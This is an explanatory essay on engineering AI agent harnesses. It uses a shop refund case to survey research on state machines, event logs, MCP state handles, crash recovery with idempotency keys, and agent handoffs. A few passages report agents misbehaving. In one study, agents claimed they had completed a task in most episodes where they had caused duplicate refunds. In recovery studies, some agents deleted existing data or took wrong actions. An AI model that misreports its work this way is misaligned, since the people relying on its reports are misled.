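OpenHands, an open-source coding agent, is built around such an object. Wang, Rosenberg and colleagues (2026) explain in *The OpenHands Software Agent SDK* why they rebuilt it this way. In the old version, the agent and the sandbox for its tools ran as separate processes. Their records of the state could differ, and either process could crash while the other kept running. The settings were spread over more than 140 fields in 15 classes, and two runs with identical parameters could behave differently.

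In the new version, the definitions of the agent, its tools and its model cannot change after the harness creates them. Everything that changes is in one conversation state, which combines a few typed fields with an event log. One field is the agent's status. When a tool call needs the user's approval, the harness sets the status to "waiting for confirmation", and the agent pauses until the user answers. Another program can see that the agent is waiting without interpreting the conversation.

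Wang and colleagues ran the old and new versions of OpenHands side by side for 15 days. The old version had 78.0 failures caused by the system itself per 1,000 conversations, and the new version had 30.0. We can't infer much about typed state from this difference, because most of the old version's failures came from communication between its two processes, including 43.0 per 1,000 from failed authentication. The new version avoids that communication by running everything in one process.

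The redesign by itself didn't make the agent perform better either. On SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of software fixes, Claude Sonnet 4 solved 68.0% of the tasks with both versions of the agent. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved from 64.6% to 72.8%, which Wang and colleagues attribute to the new version's support for extended reasoning.

A type check also can't detect a wrong value of the right type. If the model took "it" to mean the whole order, the model would record $335 instead of $240, and the check would still pass. The harness can check fields against each other, for example by confirming that `amount` equals the price of `item_to_refund` in the order lookup. This would catch a record with "coat" and $335, but not one that lists both items and $335. To catch the second error, someone has to reread the customer's message, so an interpretation like this should include a reference to the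 message it came from.

### State machines

A state machine adds rules about order. It has a fixed set of states and a list of permitted moves between them. For the refund, the list could be:

```
awaiting_approval -> approved   manager approves
awaiting_approval -> refused    manager refuses
approved          -> refunded   payment system confirms
refunded          -> closed     agent has told the customer
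```

There is no move from `awaiting_approval` to `refunded`, so the harness can reject a refund call at 10:15 without reading the transcript.

The best-known test of state machines for language models is from 2024. In *StateFlow* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), the machine guides the model through a task. For database questions it has six states: Init, Observe, Solve, Verify, Error and End. The harness picks the next state with a function

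δ(current state, history) → next state.

Most of the rules for the database task are simple text matches. An error message moves the agent to the Error state, successfully viewing a table's columns moves it to Solve, and a successful query moves it to Verify. In each state, the model receives a short instruction for that step alone.

Wu and colleagues compared this with ReAct, a common method in which one long prompt covers the whole task and the model alternates between reasoning and acting. They also rewrote the ReAct prompt to follow roughly the same workflow as the state machine. The table gives success rates on 1,034 database tasks, with the total cost of the model calls in brackets.

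| | GPT-3.5-Turbo | GPT-4-Turbo |
|---|---|---|
| **ReAct** | 50.7% ($17.70) | 60.2% ($147) |
| **ReAct, rewritten prompt** | 57.7% ($18.10) | 57.9% ($141) |
| **StateFlow** | 63.7% ($3.82) | 69.3% ($36) |

The rewritten prompt alone produced slightly more than half of the gain with GPT-3.5-Turbo and none of it with GPT-4-Turbo, where the state machine scored nine points higher than the original prompt. Costs fell mainly because the ReAct prompt, with its worked examples, had 2,043 tokens and was sent at every step, while StateFlow's longest instruction had 400.

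Both models date from 2023, so these figures are mostly of historical interest. They also measure the effect of guiding a model, since StateFlow's state machine selects which instruction the model sees, and a wrong move wastes a query. The evidence for using rules to block forbidden actions comes instead from the gates that Reddy and colleagues tested in the airline tasks.

A newer test with Claude Sonnet 4.5 had less encouraging results. *Separable Pathways for Causal Reasoning* (2026), by Alderete, Benthall and colleagues at the company Amigo AI, adapts a puzzle from child psychology. A detector lights up when certain objects are on it, and the agent has to find out which objects matter and whether any one of them is enough to light it or all are required. In the main version, the rule changes without warning after the detector has lit up three times.

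One experiment compared three agents over 110 episodes each. The first had only a description of the task and answered correctly 87.3% of the time. The second followed a graph of four states (test single objects, test combinations, evaluate the hypotheses, verify) and answered correctly 77.3% of the time. The third had the same graph plus monitors that could add a state when something unexpected happened, and it answered correctly 89.1% of the time.

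The ten-point drop with the fixed graph may be due to chance (p = 0.077). It came from agents that stopped too early. In 24 episodes, the agent with the fixed graph answered immediately after the third activation, when the rule had changed but the agent hadn't yet seen any sign of the change. The agent without a graph did so in 12 episodes and the one with monitors in 10. Once an agent had made at least one observation under the new rule, it answered correctly at least 97% of the time in all three designs.

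The fixed graph did help when the new rule was harder to work out. Alderete and colleagues credit it with 94% of the gain in accuracy on those puzzles, counting only episodes in which the agent had seen evidence of the change. They began counting this way partway through the project, after noticing the early stopping.

### When something happens that has no state

A fixed list of states can't represent situations its designer didn't foresee. For example, the refund state machine has no state for a coat that the courier loses on the way back to the shop. An agent that must always be in one of the listed states will describe this case wrongly.

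Adding states during the run is only a partial answer. Alderete and colleagues had written all four possible additions in advance, including one for a changed rule, so the designers had anticipated the change even though it was new to the agent. They had also written states for a detector that responds to the order of the objects and for one that responds at random, but neither state brought a reliable improvement.

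A simpler option is to add one general state for problems. StateFlow has an Error state of this kind, which its agents entered in 20% of the hardest database tasks and 9% of the easy ones. The shop could add a state called `needs_person`, which the agent can enter from any other state, with a free-text field for the explanation. While a case is in that state, the harness would reject every call that moves money. The state machine then controls only the few steps that need it, and the text can describe whatever has happened. Nobody has to predict the problem in advance, though I know of no test of this arrangement.

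### Event logs

With an event log, the harness never edits the state directly but computes it from the events:

state after n events = f(state after n − 1 events, event n).

The function f is an ordinary program that contains the shop's rules, and the computation starts from an empty state. Here it is over six events of the returns case:

| n | Event n | State after n events |
|---|---|---|
| **1** | 10:08 lookup of order 5512: coat $240, boots $95 | items and prices known; nothing pending |
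| **2** | 10:09 stock check: larger coat, 0 | as before; exchange not possible |
| **3** | 10:12 customer accepts a refund for the coat | pending: refund of $240, email to customer; blocker: no approval requested |
| **4** | 10:14 agent asks manager to approve $240 | same pending items; blocker: approval requested, not received |
| **5** | 11:02 manager approves $240 | same pending items; no blocker |
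| **6** | 11:04 payment system confirms refund of $240 | done: refund; pending: email to customer |

f adds the blocker at event 3 because $240 exceeds the $200 limit, and removes it at event 5 because there is now an approval for the same amount. To see the state at 10:15, an engineer runs f over the first four events.

If event 3 is wrong because the agent misread the customer, the state that f computes from it will be wrong too. The correction is another event, so the log shows both the mistake and when someone fixed it. The rules in f also need to be recorded. If the shop raises its limit to $250 next month and an engineer reruns the old events with the new f, the blocker will never appear, and the wait for the manager will look unnecessary.

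#### The model proposes, the harness decides

A log is only useful if false events stay out of it. dos Santos Filho (2026), in *ESAA*, describes a design for software projects in which the model can't write to the log or the project's files. It can only propose. In the returns case, a proposal might look like this:

```
{ "propose": "issue_refund", "order": 5512,
  "item": "coat", "amount": 240 }
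```

The harness then proceeds as follows:

1. It checks the proposal against a schema, which lists the required fields and their types.
2. It checks the proposal against a contract that says which actions are allowed for this kind of task.
3. If either check fails, it appends a rejection to the log and changes nothing else.
4. If both pass, it carries out the action and appends the events.
5. It recomputes the state and saves it, along with a hash, a short code that changes if anything in the saved state changes.

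A contract for the shop would reject the refund at 10:15 because it lacked an approval, but would accept it at 11:03. ESAA also has a rule that a finished task stays finished. If someone later finds a defect, the agent files an issue, which opens a new task and leaves the old task's history unchanged.

The last step makes it possible to detect tampering and bugs. A program can replay the log, recompute the hash, and compare it with the saved one. If somebody has edited the saved state by hand, the two hashes won't match.

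dos Santos Filho tried the design on two projects, a landing page with 9 tasks and a clinical dashboard with 50. The harness rejected no output in either. He takes this as a sign that the strict format kept the models within the rules, which may be true, but it also means that neither project tested whether the harness would stop a bad proposal. There was no comparison with agents that lacked the log. The replay check came out as "ok" for the dashboard when 31 of its 50 tasks were done, because the check establishes that the saved state agrees with the log and not that the work is complete.

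The second project also logged less than the first, using 5 types of event instead of 15. Dos Santos Filho suggests that a reader can infer the missing events, such as file writes, from the sequence. Leaving them out saves space but makes part of the state implicit again.

#### Replaying a run that contains a model

For a replay to give the same state every time, f must not depend on anything outside the log, such as the current time. A language model breaks this condition because it can answer the same prompt differently on different days. ActiveGraph, the system Nakajima (2026) describes in *The Log is the Agent*, therefore logs each of the model's replies under a hash of the full request. During a replay, it looks up the stored reply instead of calling the model again.

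The same method lets an engineer try an alternative without repeating the whole run. They can copy a 200-step run up to step 150, change one setting, and run only the steps after that. In Nakajima's demonstration, an agent researches three companies and records 671 events, and each claim in its final memos links back to the model call that produced it. The demonstration uses recorded replies throughout, so two runs give identical logs by design. Nakajima doesn't claim that the log makes the agent more accurate.

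ActiveGraph doesn't prevent a programmer from breaking the condition. A component that reads the clock, for example, runs normally, and the error appears only when someone replays the run in a strict mode that compares each new event with the old one.

#### Computing the model's input from the log

L3M, a harness from Amazon, keeps the full log apart from the model's input, as Anthropic's hosted agent service does. Eisenach, George and colleagues (2026), in *L3M*, describe the input as a *view*, which the harness computes afresh from the log:

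1. It leaves out anything that a later event has retracted, such as steps the agent has undone.
2. It replaces stretches of the log with their summaries, if it has made any.
3. It turns changes of state, such as a new budget, into short notes in the next user message.
4. It puts the result into the format that the model's provider expects.

Records that the model doesn't need, such as token counts, stay in the log but aren't included in the model's input. A bad summary can mislead the model, but the original events remain in the log, so the harness can write a better summary from them. OpenHands similarly stores each summary as an event and applies it only when it builds the model's input.

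Eisenach and colleagues wrote L3M in Lean, a language in which programmers can prove facts about their programs. They proved that two logs with the same records always produce the same view. The log doesn't include the version of the formatting code or the notes the harness added for that provider's model, so an engineer also needs those to reproduce an exact request.

For the shop, the main benefit is that the view can include information the agent hasn't repeated. The harness could put the open blockers and the $200 rule at the end of every input, however long ago they were logged. This would generalize Chen's fix for rules lost in compaction.

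### What an event log costs

Wang and colleagues measured how much time and storage event logging takes in OpenHands. They took 39,870 stored events from 433 SWE-bench Verified conversations and wrote them to disk again using the product's own code. The median time to store an event was 0.20 milliseconds, and 95% of events took no more than 0.31 milliseconds. A model call usually takes between 1 and 30 seconds, so the median write adds at most about 0.02% to that time. A typical conversation took up 380 kilobytes.

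These conversations averaged only 92 events, and the longest had 358. Recomputing the state of the longest took 18.9 milliseconds. Recovery after a crash also requires a search for unfinished actions, and its maximum time is under 20 milliseconds in the paper's text but 32.1 in its table. The time grows with the log, so an agent that runs for weeks would need checkpoints. The test used local files, and a remote database would be slower.

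ESAA's format also adds a small overhead to each model call, which dos Santos Filho estimates at 200 to 500 tokens. The largest overhead is probably the time engineers spend deciding what counts as an event and keeping f correct, which none of these studies measured.

### State on a tool server

Some state, such as a shopping basket, an open browser window or a half-finished return, is held on a tool's server, and the agent needs a way to refer to it. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting agents to tools, used to offer *sessions* for this purpose. The server could issue a session identifier when the agent's application connected, and the application would attach it to every later request without showing it to the model. A tool called `add_item`, for example, would add to the session's basket.

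The current specification, which the Model Context Protocol (2026) project released on July 28, removes sessions. If a server needs to remember something between calls, it gives the model an identifier, called a *handle*, and the model passes it back as an ordinary argument. At the shop, this would look as follows:

```
open_return(order=5512)            -> return_id: ret_k4x9
request_approval(ret_k4x9, $240)   -> sent to manager
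issue_refund(ret_k4x9)             -> rejected: no approval yet
```

In *Sessionless MCP via Explicit State Handles*, the proposal behind the change, Alexander (2026) argues that sessions failed because nobody knew how long one lasted. ChatGPT started a new session for every tool call, so a shopping basket could vanish before the agent added a second item. Most desktop applications kept one session until the user closed the program, so all conversations in that time shared a basket. The Agentic AI Foundation likewise describes how instructions from one conversation can influence another through a shared server.

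A session also allowed only one of each resource, such as one basket and one browser. Alexander gives the example of an agent that sends several subagents to shop for one order. They should share a basket, but each needs its own browser. Subagents that share a session interfere with each other's browsing, while separate sessions leave them filling separate baskets. With handles, the main agent creates one basket and passes its identifier to all the subagents, and each subagent opens its own browser.

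Few servers will have to change. In an automated survey of 1,000 open-source MCP servers, 90.0% didn't refer to session identifiers, and 2.5% used them to store application state. The other servers can still hold hidden state. According to Alexander, the most common servers with state run as a process on the user's own computer and keep the state in memory until the process ends. Those servers never had session identifiers, so the 2.5% doesn't include them.

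A handle makes the reference to a record explicit, but the record's contents stay on the server. Someone who reads `ret_k4x9` in the transcript can tell which return the agent meant, but not whether the manager has approved it. The server has to offer a tool that reads the record so that the approval can be checked.

#### Can the model be trusted with the handle?

The model now has to copy the identifier correctly into every call, whereas with sessions the application kept track of it. Alexander says current models already copy file paths, web addresses and commit hashes reliably, and the MCP team reports that handles worked better for them than hidden sessions. Neither gives measurements. In the MD5 experiment, the most common new error was putting correct values in the wrong places, so an agent with five open returns might well use a valid handle for the wrong customer. The server could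 catch this if each call also had to include the order number.

Compaction is a bigger risk. If a summary leaves out the handle, the agent can no longer reach the record. An agent with a session would also forget what was in its basket, as Alexander points out, but its next call would still reach the same basket. An agent that has lost `ret_k4x9` may open a second return for the same coat and ask the manager again. A tool that lists the open returns for an order would let the agent recover the handle, and the server could refuse to open a duplicate.

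The harness can't easily protect handles such as `ret_k4x9`, because MCP doesn't distinguish them from other text. Alexander suggests that a later version of the protocol could label them, so that harnesses could identify which ones to keep through a compaction or pass on to another agent.

Handles also end up in chat logs and in other agents' prompts, where strangers may see them. A server that can identify its callers should therefore check on every call that the caller is allowed to use the handle. If the server can't identify its callers, anyone who has the handle can use it, so Alexander recommends long, random handles that expire.

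#### State inside the message

Sometimes a tool needs the user's input before it can continue. Under the old protocol, the server could keep a connection open and store its progress. Now it returns its question and, if needed, a block of its own state, and the application repeats the original call with the answer and the block included. In an example from Model Context Protocol (2026), a tool asks whether to delete three files, and the block is encoded text containing the step number and the file names. Any copy of the server can continue the work because the repeated call contains everything it needs.

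### Will better models make this unnecessary?

Liu and colleagues argue that the scripts developers write to manage a model's context are brittle, and that the model should learn to manage its context itself. Some evidence suggests that better models need less help. GPT-4o handled position swaps that GPT-3.5 had failed on. With a stronger model, StateFlow's advantage over ReAct shrank on database tasks but grew from 3.5 to 7.5 points on shell-command tasks. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, a fixed graph of states didn't raise overall accuracy on the easier version of the detector puzzle.

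In all of these cases, the structure helps the model think, and I expect that kind of help to matter less over time. But in the tests by Reddy and colleagues, gates seemed to help GPT-5.2 almost as much as the much weaker GPT-4o mini. A gate stops an action that the shop's records don't permit, rather than supplying reasoning that the model lacks. This is useful even for a strong model, because a customer can still deceive it.

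Even a perfect model would need some records. At 11:03, it can't act on the manager's approval of the refund unless the approval is in its input, and the manager can't inspect the model to check the status it is using for order 5512. Better models may change who writes the record. StateLM writes its own notes, and MCP has moved identifiers from a hidden header into text that the model handles. In both cases, giving the model more responsibility made more of the state visible.

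## How can an interrupted run resume without repeating or skipping an action?

A harness can resume safely if it records each action before sending it and the outside service recognises repeated requests. Otherwise, the harness has to find out whether the action took effect. In simulated tests, strong models rarely repeat an action when a query can show that it succeeded, but often repeat one when the first request is still on its way.

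### A crash in the middle of a refund

At 11:04 the harness sends the payment system a request to refund $240 for the coat. The payment system issues the refund, but the harness crashes before it stores the result. When the harness restarts, the last event in its log is the manager's approval at 11:02, so the refund still appears pending and nothing blocks the harness from sending the request again.

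If the harness acts on this state, it sends the refund again and the customer gets $480. If it does not resend the refund, she has her money, but the case stays open and she never gets the confirmation email. If the crash came before the request was sent, she never gets the money either. The log is the same whether the crash came before or after the request was sent, and a checkpoint from 11:03 doesn't show which happened either.

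An agent can get into this position without a crash. Some agents write short programs that make several calls at once. If the third call fails, the first two have already taken effect, and the agent often rewrites the program and runs all of it again. Trofimov and Novikov (2026) studied such failures in recorded AppWorld runs in *Agent Recovery Gone Wrong*. In 30 of 143 cases where the database confirmed that part of the program had taken effect, the agent then caused harm that remained at the end of the run. The rate is 24.6% when weighted to the full collection of runs (95% interval: 15.6% to 34.4%).

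Twenty of the 30 cases involved a duplicated action. In the others, the agent deleted existing data or took a new, incorrect action, such as ordering the wrong product. More than half of the 143 cases came from one small model, gpt-oss-20b, and most of the rest came from GPT-4-generation models, so current flagship models may do better.

### Recording the intention first

Databases use *write-ahead logging* to recover from crashes. The database writes a description of each change to a durable log before making the change, and after a crash it uses the log to finish or reverse incomplete work. An agent's harness can do something similar:

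```
11:04:07  intention  refund $240, coat, order 5512
                     key: refund-5512-line1
11:04:08  sending
          (crash)
```

Both entries must be on disk before the request goes out. Otherwise the crash could erase the intention and leave the refund. After a restart, the harness can then sort the case by what it finds:

| In the log | What happened to the refund | What the harness can do |
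|---|---|---|
| **No intention** | it never left | continue as normal |
| **Intention only** | it never left | send it or drop it |
| **Intention and "sending"** | unknown | resend with the key, or ask |
| **Intention and result** | it went through | continue with the email |

*Agent libOS* (2026), a design for an agent runtime, distinguishes between crashes that leave no result in much the same way. The log narrows the uncertainty to a single action, but the harness still needs the payment system to resolve it.

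### Idempotency keys

An *idempotency key* is an identifier the sender attaches to a request so the service can recognise a repeat. If the payment system has already processed `refund-5512-line1`, it returns the original result and pays nothing more. The harness can therefore resend the request until it gets an answer, without knowing whether the first attempt succeeded. Li (2026), in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, proves that this produces exactly one refund even if the original request is still on its way, provided the service carries out each key at most once.

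Li also built LIMBO, a set of simulated services for tasks such as billing, email and software deployment. Li ran nine recent models through 25,930 episodes, most with a planted fault. A program counted how often each action took effect. In the standard version, only billing and one social platform accepted keys. When every service accepted them, the four models in this comparison attached a key in 98% of episodes, and the duplicate rate fell from 28% to 4%.

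The remaining duplicates occurred when an agent sent its first attempt without a key or changed the key for the retry, for example by adding "-retry1". In 432 cases where the first request was merely late and the agent resent it under the original key, there were no duplicates.

Models are a poor source of keys for identifying operations. Trofimov and Novikov had gpt-oss-20b label each operation with a key in 17 episodes. This didn't measurably reduce harm, because the model gave the same operation a new key when it rewrote its code. They cite another study, Rubicon, in which agents generated new keys in 29 of 66 recoveries.

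A key computed from the content of the call can block repeated writes that the task requires. In Trofimov and Novikov's sample, such a key would have matched every harmful write in 14 to 18 of the 30 harmful recoveries. In 30 episodes, it would also have matched writes that the task required, such as adding a product to the cart again after emptying it. Similarly, a customer who returns two identical coats is owed two identical refunds, and a key based only on the product and amount would block one of them.

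It seems better for the harness to create the key when it logs the intention, and to tie the key to the particular debt. *Mnemosyne* (2026) describes a system that checks an agent's proposals before committing them. In one example, an agent tries to pay a hotel deposit twice by changing the payment provider's key, and the system rejects or escalates the second payment because it is for the same deposit.

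Keys can also expire. The framework in *Agent-First Tool API* (2026) stores them for 24 hours by default. If the shop's payment system had the same limit and the harness stayed down for a weekend, resending the refund on Monday could pay the customer again, even with the right key.

### Finding out what happened

On restart, the harness scans the log for intentions that have no result. If it can't safely resend them, it has to query the outside service. Comparing the record with the outside world and correcting the record is called *reconciliation*. For order 5512, the harness runs the read-back check. If it finds the refund, it logs the missing result and moves on to the email.

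In *Idempotency Is Not Recovery*, Xu (2026) tested recovery by crashing a small agent runtime at planned points. With logged intentions, keys and reconciliation, the runtime repeated no actions in 200 crash and replay trials. Three simpler versions each repeated 117. Without reconciliation, the runtime still caused no duplicates, but it couldn't determine the outcome in any of the 100 trials where it crashed after the action took effect. This follows from the design, because the runtime reports an unfinished action as ambiguous and doesn't resend it under the same key.

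The full runtime handled about one-seventh as many actions per second as the simplest version. The slowdown should matter less for a working agent, which spends most of its time waiting for the model. Xu used prerecorded model replies, so the trials don't show how a model would behave after a restart.

In Li's tests, the six strongest models usually queried the service before retrying an action, so they repeated it in only 0.5% of episodes where it had succeeded but the confirmation was lost. Two weaker models repeated it in 18%. Every task included an instruction to perform each action exactly once. When Li removed that instruction, the duplicate rate on faults that a query could resolve rose from 29% to 51% for the weaker models and from 4% to 7% for the stronger ones.

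### When the answer comes too early

Any read-back check can miss an action that is slow to take effect, such as a refund that has not yet appeared in the list. *RetryBench* (2026) tests models on this ambiguity. In Li's tests, when a request took effect 90 seconds after it was sent, the six strongest models checked, found nothing and sent a duplicate in 56% of episodes. When the network delivered one request twice, duplicates occurred in 74% of episodes. No error prompted the models to check, so only a key on the original request could have prevented the duplication.

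Without keys, better checking can't fully solve this. Consider two cases that both begin with a timeout:

1. The request is lost, and the refund never happens.
2. The request arrives late, and the refund happens after a delay δ.

Suppose the harness always completes the refund in the first case within time T, which requires it to resend the request by then. Let λ be the time a completed refund takes to appear in a query. If δ > T + λ, every query before the resend gives the same answer in both cases, so the harness also resends in the second case and the customer receives two refunds.

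A limit on how late a request can take effect solves this problem, because the harness can wait until that time has passed, plus λ, before checking. With Li's fixed delay of 90 seconds, waiting 120 seconds meant that the action took effect exactly once in 99% of episodes. When delays ranged from 40 seconds to two hours, waiting an hour achieved this in only 84% of episodes, and an episode took an average of 50 simulated minutes. With keys on every write, attached by the harness where possible, the figure was 94% and an episode took 1.5 minutes.

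Harnesses can also cause duplicates, because many client libraries automatically resend a request that times out. When Li added this behaviour without keys, the share of episodes with exactly the required effects fell from 72% to 50%. A person reading the agent's report may not notice a duplicate. In the main experiment, the agent reported that it had completed the task in 90% of the episodes with a duplicate.

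### Compensating actions

If the refund has gone out twice, the shop can't delete the second payment. It can only take a *compensating action*, a new action that offsets an earlier one, such as charging the customer $240. Engineers use the term *saga* for a long process in which each step has a compensating action.

*Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation* (2026) points out that compensation can fail, cost money or be incomplete. The customer's card may have expired, and the shop can't unsend a mistaken email, only send a correction. Li still counts a duplicate that the agent later reversed, because the customer was without the money in the meantime.

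Before the harness compensates for an action, it also has to know whether that action took effect. If it charges a customer to reverse a second refund that never went out, it creates a new error. *KedgeFlow* (2026), a control system for business agents, therefore requires recovery to allow for late effects before compensating. The compensating charge needs its own logged intention, key and permission, since a crash can interrupt it too.

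It may be better to delay an action that can't be undone. *Atomix* (2026) holds back effects such as emails until the workflow has made enough progress to release them. The returns agent can wait for the payment system to confirm the refund before emailing the customer.

### If there is no key and no way to ask

If the payment system doesn't accept keys and can't list past refunds, the harness can either resend the request and risk a second refund, or not resend it and risk no refund at all. Write-ahead logging shows which refund is in doubt, but not whether it went through.

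Whether to repeat or skip an action depends on which mistake would do less harm. An internal reminder is usually safe to repeat. The agent should probably refer a $240 refund to a person, who can call the payment company or check the shop's bank statement.

In Li's tests, the six strongest models were less likely to duplicate a write they had no way to check (13%) than a non-idempotent write they could check (28% to 31%). With no query available, they consulted a human operator in 87% of episodes. When they could query the service, they acted on the result even if the request was still in progress. The simulated operator could see what had happened, but the shop's manager may not be able to.

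### Why older methods need changes

In *LogAct*, Balakrishnan, Bharambe and colleagues (2026) compare four established recovery methods and explain why each falls short for agents. LogAct is their own system, developed at Meta.

| Method | How it recovers | What it needs | Where agents differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Write-ahead log** | finishes or reverses logged changes | changes in a fixed format, with ways to redo and undo them | an action can be any program the model writes |
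| **Replicated state machine** | another machine runs the same commands on its own copy | a full private copy of the state, and the same result every time | agents act on shared outside systems, and models vary |
| **Checkpoint** | reloads a saved copy and repeats later work | all relevant state in the copy | the copy doesn't include the outside world |
| **Durable workflow** | reruns the program using recorded results | steps and compensating actions defined in advance | the model chooses each step during the run |

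For example, if three machines each ran the refund command, as replicas do, the customer could receive three refunds. Restoring the harness to its 11:03 state wouldn't reverse a refund.

*Durable execution* engines, such as Temporal, come closest to what an agent needs. They record the result of each completed step. After a crash, the engine reruns the program from the start but supplies the recorded results instead of repeating the completed steps. This works only if the program requests the same steps in the same order. According to *Call-Level Revision Contracts for LLM-Authored Workflows* (2026), an incompatible edit to the program causes an error or needs a version marker.

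Calling the model again can break this condition, since on a second run it might email the customer before issuing the refund, or offer store credit instead. The harness can avoid this by replaying the model's recorded replies, as LogAct and ActiveGraph do. The harness calls the model only after reaching the end of the log and settling any unfinished action. If it called the model before settling an unfinished refund, the model might request the refund in a different form, and the harness might treat the request as a new action with a new key.

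An open-ended agent is less of a problem for durable execution than the table suggests if replies are recorded, because the loop itself is a fixed program that calls the model, runs the tool and repeats. Compensating actions are harder to prepare, because nobody knows in advance what the model will choose. *Nexus* (2026) stresses that restoring recorded progress doesn't settle whether an outside action with an uncertain outcome is safe to repeat.

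### What agent frameworks do

Khan (2026), in *Resume Means Resume*, tested how five agent frameworks resume, using simple programs in place of a model for the main tests. Their documentation makes different promises, and the frameworks don't always keep them:

- **CrewAI** promises to resume "without re-running completed work". After a crash, it ran a completed step again, although its saved state looked correct. If the step had charged a card, the customer would have paid twice.
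- **LangGraph** didn't repeat earlier steps when it resumed after a pause for approval. After Khan killed the process, it repeated a task whose result it had already stored, contrary to its documentation.
- **LlamaIndex Workflows** warns that work before a pause may run again, and tells developers to make that work safe to repeat.
- **pydantic-graph** couldn't resume after a crash in the middle of a step, so it repeated nothing but also never finished.

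These results apply to versions from July 2026, and Khan hasn't yet released the test code.

An action can also repeat if several processes resume the same run at once. In each of ten trials, 16 processes resumed a LangGraph run from a single approval, and the approved action happened 16 times. Two of the shop's servers could similarly pick up the manager's approval and refund the coat twice. Khan's repair requires a process to claim the approval in shared storage before acting. With this repair, one process proceeded and the others stopped before running the step.

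### Recovery in LogAct

In LogAct, the harness writes each intended action to a shared log. Separate programs approve or reject the action, and another program, the executor, carries it out if it is approved. If the executor crashes, it adds a notice to the log instead of automatically repeating its last action. The model then proposes ways to inspect the log and the outside world and to finish or reverse the work. These proposals go through the same approval process.

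Balakrishnan and colleagues tested recovery on an agent that was computing checksums, short codes that identify a folder's contents, for 2,000 folders. They repeated the task until the eighth run exceeded a three-minute limit, and stopped that run after it had completed 1,184 folders. A recovery agent read the log, counted the lines in the output file and identified the 816 folders that remained. It also found that the original program listed files very slowly. It replaced that part and processed the remaining folders in 0.36 seconds, after about half a minute of inspection.

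This was a single demonstration, and the recovery agent had instructions to avoid repeating work and to fix obvious causes of slowness. The task was also easy to resume, because computing a checksum twice does no harm and the output file showed exactly how far the first agent had got. Balakrishnan and colleagues acknowledge that recovery by a model can't guarantee a clean result. To recover the refund in the same way, the agent would need access to a list of refunds in the payment system that includes any still in progress.

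## What should one agent pass to the next?

The best handoff depends on what the receiver has to do. A transcript from a capable sender saves the receiver a lot of work, but a strong model can do better without a weaker model's transcript. Summaries preserve facts well but often weaken the rules attached to them. Whatever else the sender passes on, a program should copy any open *blocker* (an unmet condition that forbids an action until someone resolves it) into fixed fields.

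Suppose the shop splits the work between two agents. The returns agent talks to customers, and a refund agent pays out and sends the confirmation email. At 10:15 the returns agent hands over order 5512, and the manager hasn't yet approved the refund. The handoff could take any of these forms:

| What passes | Best case for it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| **Full transcript** | nobody has to guess which details will matter | long, and includes the sender's mistakes |
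| **Free summary** | short, and can explain anything | the writer decides what to leave out |
| **Record with fixed fields** | a program can check it for gaps | has no field for what its designer didn't foresee |
| **Changed files only** | the receiver judges the work afresh | loses reasons, failed attempts and instructions |
| **Internal activations** | fast, and keeps what the model computed | neither a person nor an ordinary program can read it |

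### The case for the whole transcript

The best-known argument for passing everything is *Don't Build Multi-Agents* (Yan, 2025), published by Cognition, the company that makes the coding agent Devin. The paper describes an agent that has to build a copy of the game Flappy Bird. The agent assigns the background to one subagent and the bird to another. The first builds scenery in the style of Super Mario Bros., and the second builds a bird that doesn't match it. Giving both subagents the original request doesn't fully solve this, because each still makes choices about style that the request left open.

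Yan draws two principles from this. One is to "share full agent traces, not just individual messages". The other is that actions carry implicit decisions, which conflict when agents can't see each other's work. In the returns case, the agent decided to offer the customer her money back and not store credit, although it may never have described this as a decision. If the record has no field for that decision, the refund agent might write an email offering a voucher.

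Yan therefore recommended a single agent that does all the work in sequence. For very long tasks he suggested a separate model that compresses the history into key events and decisions, and warned that this is hard to get right.

Ten months later, Yan (2026), in *Multi-Agents*, narrowed the advice. He still argues against several agents writing code in parallel, but reports that other agents can usefully assist a single writer. What they should receive depends on their job:

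- **A reviewer** works best with no shared context. Cognition's review agent looks at the changed code and finds an average of two bugs in each set of changes that Devin proposes, about 58% of them severe. Yan suggests that a fresh reviewer questions choices the first agent took for granted, and that a shorter input makes the model more accurate.
- **An adviser** should get a copy of the full context. When a weaker model consults a stronger one, it may not know which details matter, so Cognition doesn't let it choose them.

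The adviser arrangement worked well between frontier models from different companies. It worked poorly with SWE-1.5, Cognition's own smaller model, which wasn't good enough at judging when to ask for help and what to ask. All of this is Cognition's account of its own product, without a published comparison of the alternatives.

### Taking over a half-finished task

In *Handoff Debt*, KC and Budathoki (2026) compared four kinds of information that a second agent can receive about the first agent's unfinished work. They had the open model Qwen3.6-27B start on 75 software fixes from SWE-bench Verified and interrupted each attempt at up to three points: after the first edit, after the first test result, and after the first edit following a failed test. This gave 181 half-finished tasks. A second agent then took over the same files with one of the four kinds of information.

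The table shows the share of tasks solved and, in brackets, the median number of *events*, meaning the model's actions and the results it received.

| Passed on with the files | Qwen takes over | Gemma takes over | Devstral takes over |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Nothing** | 46.4% (99) | 42.5% (49) | 34.3% (175) |
| **Full trace** | 52.5% (41) | 49.2% (21) | 49.2% (73) |
| **Free summary** | 51.4% (53) | 44.2% (33) | 43.6% (123) |
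| **Fixed fields** | 50.8% (55) | 43.6% (39) | 44.8% (125) |

Any account of the earlier work saved the next agent effort. Without one, it had to find out what its predecessor had changed and tested, and why. This took the most work after a failed test, when the median for agents given only the files ranged from 122 events (Qwen) to 191 (Devstral).

The full trace was the best option for all three successors, both in tasks solved and in events. Its median first input was 87,000 characters, compared with about 10,000 for either kind of notes. Successors given the trace still processed fewer tokens in total than with the files alone, because they took far fewer steps. Compared with a summary, the trace led to more tokens for Qwen (811,000 versus 602,000) but fewer for Devstral (1.66 million versus 2.3 million).

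Notes with fixed fields did no better than free summaries. The fields covered the changed files, test evidence, remaining uncertainty, the risk of undoing changes and how to verify the result. A good free summary of a coding task probably includes most of that. The gains from either kind of notes in the number of tasks solved were statistically significant only for Devstral.

The solved rates partly reflect the predecessor's work, because in 61 of the 181 cases it had already fixed the problem and the successor only had to avoid breaking the fix. In the 110 cases that still needed work, successors with only the files finished 13.6% to 23.6%, and those with the most helpful account finished 23.6% to 28.2%. The prompts also told successors to treat the account as historical evidence and to check the files before relying on it, which may have limited the harm from errors in the account.

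### When one model is stronger than the other

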